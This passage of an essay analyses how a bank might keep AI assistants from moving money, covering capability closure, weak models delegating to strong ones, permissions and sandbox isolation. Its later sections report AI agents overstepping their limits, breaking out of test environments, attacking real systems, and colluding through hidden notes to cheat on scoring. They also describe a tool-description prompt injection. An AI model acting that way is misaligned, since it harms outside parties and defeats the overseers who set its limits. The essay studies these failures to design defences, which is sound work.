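$$\operatorname{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

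A system with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ can't use the rule, so it is safe. A system with both can use the rule and reaches $f$.

Checking two sets of capabilities separately can fail only when some rule requires several capabilities together. If every rule had only one condition, any unsafe capability in the closure of the combined set would trace back to a single starting capability. That starting capability would belong to one of the two original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

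Joint dependencies seem to be common. Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public collections and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of them (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). These were ordinary tasks in which some step needed several earlier results, like the travel assistant's package. The figure doesn't measure how often a joint dependency leads to something harmful, and Spera doesn't claim that it does. It relies largely on an automated rule for spotting dependencies, which people checked by hand on a tenth of the records. A planned replication on two more collections had not yet produced results.

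Spera has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. He acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians had worked out the same kind of closure by 1976, and security researchers have studied for decades how an intruder can combine minor permissions into a major one. The theorem is still worth knowing because it is easy to forget when a different team approves each new tool.

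### Build A with a browser and a stronger model

Suppose one team at the bank gives build A a browser with a saved staff login so it can look up fees and statements on the bank's internal website, which also has a page for making payments. Whenever the team asks build A to pay a stranger, it gets lost in the menus, so the browser passes its safety check.

Another team lets build A send difficult questions to a large model. The team tests this on a copy of build A without the browser. The large model can explain how to fill in a payments page, but the copy can't open one, so this addition passes too.

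Let $t$ stand for reading messages and writing text, $b$ for the browser, $s$ for access to the stronger model, $p$ for a workable plan for making a transfer, and $f$ for the transfer itself. Two rules describe the situation:

$$\{t, s\} \to \{p\}, \qquad \{t, b, p\} \to \{f\}$$

| What build A has | What the rules add | Can it make a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Nothing | No |
| Text and the browser | Nothing | No, because it has no plan |
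| Text and the stronger model | A plan | No, because it has no means |
| Text, the browser and the stronger model | A plan, then a transfer | Yes |

Once both additions are live, build A can open the payments page, copy its text to the large model, ask what to click, click it, and repeat until the money has gone. The bank's mistake was to test the large model on a copy that lacked the browser, although neither team made a mistake about its own addition.

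The obvious remedy is to recompute the closure of the whole system after every addition, which is quick even for a long list of rules. Removals don't require this, since taking capabilities away from a safe set can't make it unsafe.

But the calculation only covers combinations that somebody has thought to list, such as a plan and a browser together allowing a transfer. The rules can also change without any change to build A. If the web team redesigns the payments page so that a payment takes two clicks, build A may then need only the browser.

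The closure also treats every capability as all or nothing. Build A either can plan a transfer or can't, whereas a real model might get through the menus once in 200 attempts. Spera leaves a probabilistic version for later work, so for now a single success has to count as having the capability.

A more serious problem is that build A may not need the bank's stronger model. A thief can write a list of steps himself, or get one from another strong model, and paste it into the chat. The team that tested the browser asked build A to pay a stranger but didn't tell it how. If build A can follow simple directions, the table's row for text and the browser is wrong whenever the user already has a plan.

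This also makes O'Brien and colleagues' point that people can search without a model less reassuring. The point holds for knowledge, because the thief can get the same pages from the same search engine, but not for the browser, because build A has a staff login and the thief doesn't. Plans are easy to bring in from outside, so the bank should be most careful about tools that give build A access the bank's customers don't have.

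### The guarantee moves to the called model

Before the two additions, a thief who asked build A for a payment could not get one, however well he argued. Now build A passes his request to the stronger model, and the payment depends on that model's willingness to help. The bank has replaced an inability with a trained refusal or an instruction, probably without noticing, because build A's weights and prompt have not changed.

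The risk now behaves differently as attempts accumulate. Let $c$ be the chance that the stronger model supplies a usable plan and $e$ the chance that build A then carries it out correctly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one payment in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - c\,e)^n$$

Suppose the stronger model helps 5% of the time and build A follows the steps correctly 40% of the time. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, and fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one payment. Build A's unreliability still reduces the risk a little, because it makes $e$ smaller, but a persistent thief can make up for that by trying more often.

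This arrangement may be weaker than build B. Both depend on a large model refusing, but build B's model receives the whole conversation and the bank's rules, while the model that build A calls receives only what build A sends. That might be the text of a web page and a question about which button to press next, with no mention of a stranger or a doubtful story.

If a caller admitted early that the money was somebody else's payroll, as in FraudBench, build B could at least retain the admission. The model that build A calls wouldn't have it unless build A passed it on, and build A has no training in recognising which details matter. Refusals also depend heavily on a request's apparent purpose, and a weak model that shortens a request may well leave the purpose out.

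Systems that divide work among models often restrict what each one sees, for good reasons. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial product that directs several companies' models. Any of these models may use functions in the customer's environment, but during a task each can see another's actions only if the directing model has put them on its access list. Sakana AI found that without this separation, later models tended to follow the first one's approach and so added little. The models do see tool calls from earlier in the conversation, which would help against some attacks that unfold slowly.

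The separation causes problems even when nobody is attacking. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) studied systems in which one model hands web searches to others and found that the boundary between them blocks useful information. For example, the delegating model may never be told that a search failed or which sources support an answer. Instructing the searching models to report their failures helped only a little. The experiments used small sets of factual questions and looked mainly at information lost on its way back to the delegating model, but information can presumably be lost in the other direction too.

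The bank could send its rules and the whole conversation to the stronger model. That would give the stronger model the information it was missing, but it would then be in the same position as build B, with build A relaying messages. The bank would have roughly the same guarantee as with build B, plus the risk that build A copies an amount wrongly.

Approving each model separately wouldn't solve the problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself.

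### Can a weak model manage a strong one?

All this assumes that build A can make use of a model much more capable than itself. It may not be able to, because a poor planner might ask the wrong questions, misunderstand the answers and lose track of its progress. In that case, build A's weakness would still protect the bank after the connection.

Several studies support this view. *The Harness Effect* (2026) tested software for business agents and scored how reliably different models could hand tasks to helpers. The two best, Palmyra X6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.86 and 0.85, while fast, cheap models scored between 0.42 and 0.45. The study concludes that delegation has a "capability floor", below which letting a model delegate mostly produces failures. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct groups of agents, found that the small model Qwen3-30b-a3b was noticeably worse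 at assigning work and combining the results.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, a directing model with 8 billion weights scored 23.0 with helpers of 1.7 billion weights, 23.0 with helpers of 8 billion and 23.6 with helpers of 32 billion. Making the helpers nearly twenty times as large raised the score by only 0.6 points, which is the kind of result the bank would hope for. The study concludes that such systems are "planner-limited".

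But those helpers were still small models. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, gave a model with 8 billion weights access to much stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5. It used three tests: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines; FRAMES, which tests factual reasoning; and τ²-Bench, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. Qwen3-8B is an ordinary small model, and Orchestrator-8B is the same model trained to direct tools and other models.

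| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 | 24.2 | Not possible without tools |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools such as search and code | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools and stronger models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B with basic tools and stronger models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |

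Search and code tools barely helped Qwen3-8B on the hardest questions, although they raised GPT-5's score on those questions from 23.4 to 35.1. A model needs much less skill to benefit from a stronger model, which can do the reasoning for it, than from a search engine. With stronger models available, Qwen3-8B reached between 87% and 93% of GPT-5's scores without being trained to use them.

It managed this mostly by deferring. Su and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, which they regard as a fault because GPT-5 is expensive. For the bank, this reliance is a warning that a weak model can use a strong one simply by passing the problem on. The idea that weak models can't manage strong ones assumes that the weak model has to break the problem into parts and supervise the work. On GAIA, none of the small helpers was good enough to take over the planning, so the directing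 model still had to do it, which may be why the helpers made so little difference.

Being capable doesn't make a model good at choosing which models to call, either. When Su and colleagues offered GPT-5 the same choice of other models, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1 to 21.2 because it kept calling the weaker GPT-5-mini. Llama-3.3-70B, almost nine times the size of Qwen3-8B, scored only 19.7.

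Training makes small managers even better. Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 on all three tests at less than a third of the average cost, which is a strong commercial reason to build systems this way. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to write instructions for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some open-weight models. It averaged 77.3 across seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to divide scientific questions among commercial models, and it beat the best of them by 3.7 percentage points.

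Size still matters somewhat. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion weights, which learned to choose the same models as the larger version but wrote them worse instructions. The smaller version still outperformed all the other systems in that comparison.

Nielsen and colleagues also needed little training by the standards of the field, only 960 problems and 200 rounds. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a way to improve a directing model without changing its weights, by having another model study its past attempts and rewrite its prompt. Evidently, even limited resources for modifying a model can be enough to make it better at delegating.

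Sakana AI's product shows how little the directing model may need to do. The faster of its two versions just picks one model from a list and sends it the request, without writing anything itself. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 80.2, against 78.2 for GPT-5.5, the best model in its pool. The other version writes plans of up to five steps and scored 82.1.

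On a test of banking conversations, the two versions scored 21.7 and 20.6, little or no better than the best single models, which scored 20.6. That should not reassure a bank, because a weak model that matches the model it calls has already lost the inability that made it safe.

The standard of success also matters for the delegation scores in *The Harness Effect*. A company can't sell a feature that works less than half the time, but it would still be very useful to a thief, who can keep trying.

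These experiments used legitimate tasks, so the called models had no reason to refuse. They show how far a weak model can get when a stronger one cooperates, but they did not measure how often the stronger model would cooperate with a theft. The results are still enough to reject the claim that build A's weakness would protect the bank. The main obstacle between a thief's request and a workable plan is therefore the stronger model's refusal.

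### Where inability keeps its advantage

Connecting Build A to a stronger model does not let it make payments if nothing in the combined system can move money. The stronger model only produces text, however capable it is. In the rules above, removing $b$ keeps $f$ out of the closure whatever $s$ can do.

The condition applies to the called model's tools as well as build A's. If the bank's supplier lets the large model use its own functions, as Sakana AI does, the transfer may become possible through a connection the build A team doesn't know about. Some designs avoid this by letting a directing model share only tools it already has, as in *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a test of how well models manage helpers. The condition does not cover a customer who reads a wrong account number in the chat and makes the payment himself.

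An inability based on missing knowledge can also survive access to tools, but only if the relevant documents are secret or scattered, or if only an expert would know what to search for. Even then, filtering does little if the filtered model can call an unfiltered one that is willing to answer, so a developer who relies on ignorance has to consider every model the filtered one can call.

Considering models one at a time may not be enough if each lacks a different part of the task, because together they can do things that none of them can do reliably alone. On one set of scientific questions, Guo and colleagues found that the best single model answered 42% correctly, but that at least one of three models was right on 74%. Reaching 74% would require knowing in advance which model to believe on each question. Their trained system got 49.3%, which is still better than the best single model.

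The pool can also change without notice. When Su and colleagues replaced the stronger models with others, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, untrained Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam dropped from 30.6 to 12.6. A different change could as easily raise the score. A supplier that upgrades its large model also upgrades every small model connected to it, and a bank that tested build A the day before would have no reason to think anything had changed.

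An inability that comes from poor planning is the least likely to last once a model can call a stronger one, because stronger models are best at planning and a plan is the easiest thing for an outsider to supply. If the bank wants to connect build A to a large model, it should stop counting build A's weakness as a safeguard and rely instead on build A having no way to make payments.

Connecting build A to a stronger model might help with investment advice, where build A had no real safeguard to lose. A stronger model with a clear rule is more likely to recognise a request for advice and decline it, or at least to answer correctly that a bond fund can lose money. This works only if build A passes the question on, and a small model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to do so.

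## Limits set by permissions and isolation

Once build A can call a stronger model, the bank is protected from theft because nothing in the combined system can move money. The bank could still connect more tools if other software restricted what each one could do. Whether the guarantee still held would then depend on how people set the restrictions and whether anything capable was trying to get around them.

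### Permission rather than exclusion

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since people began sharing computers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on "permission rather than exclusion", as an allowlist does, so nobody can use anything until somebody grants access. Another, least privilege, is to give each user and program only the access its job requires.

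Saltzer and Schroeder point out that people don't notice an unwanted route into a system during normal use, because normal users don't try improper routes. An allowlist makes many mistakes easier to notice. If the bank forgets to give build A access to the page of fees, a customer's question goes unanswered and somebody complains. If the bank uses a blocklist instead and forgets to include the payments page, nobody notices the mistake until a thief asks for a payment.

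Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish protection from features that only prevent mistakes. Many commercial computers of the time had such features but couldn't stop a determined user. They thought it wrong to claim that those machines provided any security. Build B's instruction not to pay strangers is arguably a feature of this kind.

Permissions can also change. Finding out whether a user called O'Hara could read a file therefore means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. The same applies to an agent. If the payment software lets build B pay only the people on a customer's list of payees, but build B can add names to the list, the rule does little to limit whom it can pay.

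### Narrowing what an agent can do

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies these ideas to AI systems. It distinguishes affordances from permissions, which authorise a system to use its capabilities through those affordances. For example, an agent connected to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. To publish, it would need both the connection and the permission to do so.

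They recommend limiting both partly because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and how strong those capabilities would have to be. Taking away a permission doesn't require settling that disagreement, which is a considerable advantage over arguing that a model lacks certain skills.

Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. Its makers propose to give it internet access, the user's files, a calendar, and permission to read, send and delete messages. Stix and colleagues would remove internet access, because the user can supply whatever information a reply needs, and permission to delete, because archiving serves the same purpose and is reversible. They would also narrow the remaining access. The assistant might see only one folder of files and a calendar that shows when the user is busy but not why. Some of these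 limits make the assistant less useful. The example is hypothetical, so it gives no evidence of how much harm the limits would prevent.

The bank could treat build A's browser in the same way. The browser was dangerous because it came with a staff login that also worked on the payments page. The bank could replace the browser with a function that only fetches fees and statements, and put that function on a short allowlist of tools. The function's login could give read access to only the current customer's records. The bank could also block the machine running build A from contacting any address it doesn't need, so that a faulty tool can't send what it reads there.

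Someone would then have to recompute the closure of the whole system before approving each new tool. Stix and colleagues would have that person ask whether the task requires the tool and what else the tool makes possible, and repeat the review when a more capable model replaces the old one.

With these limits in place, the stronger model could still write a perfect plan for a payment and build A could still follow it, but the bank's systems would reject the login. Withholding access can therefore restore the guarantee that the browser removed, even if no one knows how well either model plans.

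### A limit that persuasion does not lift

The rejection happens in ordinary software, so the thief's story has no effect on it. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built and tested a general system of this kind for the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The programs that provide tools under this standard, called servers, often run with all the access of the person who started them, so a server for looking up maps might also be able to read private files.

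AgentBound gives each server a manifest, a file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. An enforcement program called AgentBox runs the server inside a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. The server starts with no access, and the user approves specific folders or web addresses when it runs. AgentBox stops the server if anything requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list.

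Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that documents a software project, using one server to read files and another to fetch web pages. An attacker changes a tool's description to instruct the model to erase each file after reading it and send the contents to the attacker's website. Even if the model is fully deceived and tries to do both, the erasure fails because the file server can only read the project's files, and the sending fails because the attacker's website isn't on the list of allowed addresses.

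In one experiment, researchers wrote a server to steal a secret key from the computer. With no restrictions, it succeeded. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. With file access also restricted, it couldn't read the key.

The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox stopped all nine attacks that tried to use files, programs or addresses outside the manifest. This is partly because the researchers counted an attack as preventable only if it went beyond what the manifest allowed. The attacks that stayed within the permissions succeeded. In one, a server for telling the time carried hidden instructions to send the user's cryptocurrency transfers through an address chosen by the attacker. The agent had permission to make transfers, and AgentBox does not check who receives them.

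AgentBox's protection added little delay, up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards.

Writing the manifests correctly is harder. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers, then sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most developers did not reply. Those who did accepted 17 manifests, rejected four, and were still discussing another four. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 that were accepted or rejected. One developer objected that the manifest let his server read files unnecessarily.

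Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours. The models' manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the models had left out a permission, and in the other six they had added one. If the human versions were right, most of the errors would have broken a feature rather than exposed the computer, which is how an allowlist should fail. The six unnecessary permissions could still allow harm.

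A correct manifest is no use if the software enforcing it has a flaw. AgentBox relies on Docker, a program for running containers, and on parts of the Linux operating system. An attacker who escaped Docker could ignore every manifest. So the limit doesn't depend on the model's willingness to obey, but it does depend on people configuring it correctly and on the enforcing software working as intended. Both conditions failed during tests of AI models in 2026, at different companies.

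### Anthropic's open connection

In the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed.

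The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abandon its task.

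Telling the models they had no internet access gave no protection and may have made things worse, because a model that has been told this has a reason to treat every website it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic thought the models might have behaved differently if they had been told they had access.

Anthropic also never told the models which systems they could attack. This may have seemed unnecessary, since the models supposedly couldn't reach any real systems. The bank similarly gave build A no rule against paying strangers.

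The false statement doesn't fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the attack was allowed. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

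Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That is plausible, since the models used a connection that was already open. But no isolation failed in the AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its intended scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

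Somebody has to test whether access is really absent. An engineer could have tried to open a public website from one of the machines. This takes a minute and, unlike a test for a missing skill, doesn't involve a model. The bank's engineers can log in with build A's credentials and try to make a payment themselves.

### OpenAI's break-out

The same check would not have revealed the problem at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) ran its tests in an environment with no direct internet access. The only service the models could use outside that environment was an internally hosted store for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested the environment beforehand. But the store could reach the internet to fetch software, and the models found previously unknown flaws in it that let them escape the environment.

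The store also connected agents that were supposed to work separately, because permission to install software also let them leave notes that other agents could find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. By pooling their work, the agents did things that none of them could have done alone. Stix and colleagues advise considering every action that an affordance could enable, and the store shows how difficult that is.

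The agents were searching because many of them had impossible tasks. The test required them to break into software, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. By their own account, some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task.

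Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

In early July, after the agents' activity had caused the store to fail, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store and blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, except that OpenAI blocked network routes rather than penalising actions.

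OpenAI has since changed its network so that breaking into one component should not be enough to reach the internet. A second barrier helps, but less than it would against random faults, because an agent that gets past one barrier can start working on the next. The July agents got as far as they did by combining several flaws.

OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. To measure what the models could do, the tests had left these out and reduced the models' refusals. So instructions can make isolation more reliable by reducing how often an agent tries to escape, which fits the non-adversarial principle.

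### Configuration errors and hidden flaws

The two failures call for different precautions, and a small calculation shows which matters more for a given system. Let $m$ be the chance that somebody has configured a limit wrongly. Let $v$ be the chance that the enforcing software has a flaw which the agent, or a person directing it, manages to find and use. If these are independent, the chance that the limit fails is

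$$q = 1 - (1 - m)(1 - v)$$

Suppose $m$ is 2%, and a simple test of the kind Anthropic and Irregular omitted would reduce it to 0.1%. For a small model with a few fixed functions, $v$ might be 0.1%. The test then reduces $q$ from 2.1% to 0.2%. For a very capable agent that can write and run its own programs, $v$ might be 10%, and the same test reduces $q$ only from 11.8% to 10.1%.

These numbers are invented, but for a weak system most of the risk probably comes from configuration, which people can check easily. For a strong one, most of it comes from unknown flaws. $v$ grows as agents become more capable or make more attempts, so a limit that held for last year's model may not hold for this year's. An inability that depends on isolation can therefore be temporary, like one that depends on a model's lack of skill.

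Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. OpenAI's software store was neither small nor simple, because it had to fetch and process packages from elsewhere. A payment system that accepts or rejects a login is much easier to inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that concentrating on mechanisms that seem impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

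### Build B without a transfer function

Suppose the bank removes build B's transfer function and gives it the same read-only login and blocked network as build A. Neither assistant can now make a payment, however persuasive the customer is. Build B still understands questions better than build A, and its rule against making such payments would still apply if somebody later reconnected the function.

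The remaining argument for build A is that a more capable model is better at finding gaps in its restrictions. This is a serious concern for agents like OpenAI's, which could run programs inside the environment they were trying to leave. Build B can only fill in the fields of a few functions, so it has far fewer ways to find a gap. This argument would be stronger if the bank let build B write and run code.

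Build B might also get around its limits by manipulating people. Stix and colleagues warn that more advanced future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. The bank can reduce this risk by not letting anyone grant permissions in the chat. Requests for new access would go to an engineer who doesn't talk to build B.

Removing the function also stops customers from paying their bills by asking. A narrower function could restore most of this ability. The payment software could accept payments from build B only to payees the customer has already added in another part of the app, and only up to a daily limit. If a thief talked build B into paying him, the software would reject the payment because the customer hadn't added him as a payee.

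Unlike AgentBox in the cryptocurrency attack, this limit checks the recipient. A permission blocks a harmful act only if it is specific enough to separate that act from useful ones. Permission to "make transfers" covers both paying the landlord and paying a thief, while permission to pay listed payees mostly separates the two. The bank would also have to withhold the functions that add payees and second account holders.

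Other harms are harder to separate in this way:

| Harm | What permissions can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending money to a stranger | Remove the transfer function, or limit it to listed payees | A thief may trick the customer into adding him to the list |
| Paying a listed payee too much | Set a maximum amount | Errors below the maximum |
| Revealing another customer's balance | Limit the login to the current customer's records | Very little, if the login works correctly |
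| Giving the customer a wrong account number | Almost nothing | The customer may make the payment himself |
| Recommending a fund | Almost nothing, while the assistant can write freely | Any recommendation the model writes |

A payment has to pass through software that can check its amount and recipient, but investment advice reaches the customer as text, through the same channel as every useful answer. Without market data, either assistant would give less detailed advice but could still name a fund it learned about in training. AgentBound doesn't cover this kind of harm either, since it excludes attacks that change only what a model writes.

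The bank could add a filter that reads each reply before the customer sees it. The filter runs outside the model and may catch many mistakes, but it has to judge whether a sentence is investment advice, just as the assistant did. It will sometimes be wrong, and a customer can reword a question until something gets through. So a filter can fail, just as an instruction can, and it doesn't make the assistant unable to give advice.

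Only removing free text would do that. If the software recognised a question about investments, it could show a fixed reply that the bank's lawyers had approved and a button to contact an adviser. But it might not recognise every such question, so to be certain, the bank would have to use fixed replies for everything, and then it would hardly need a language model.
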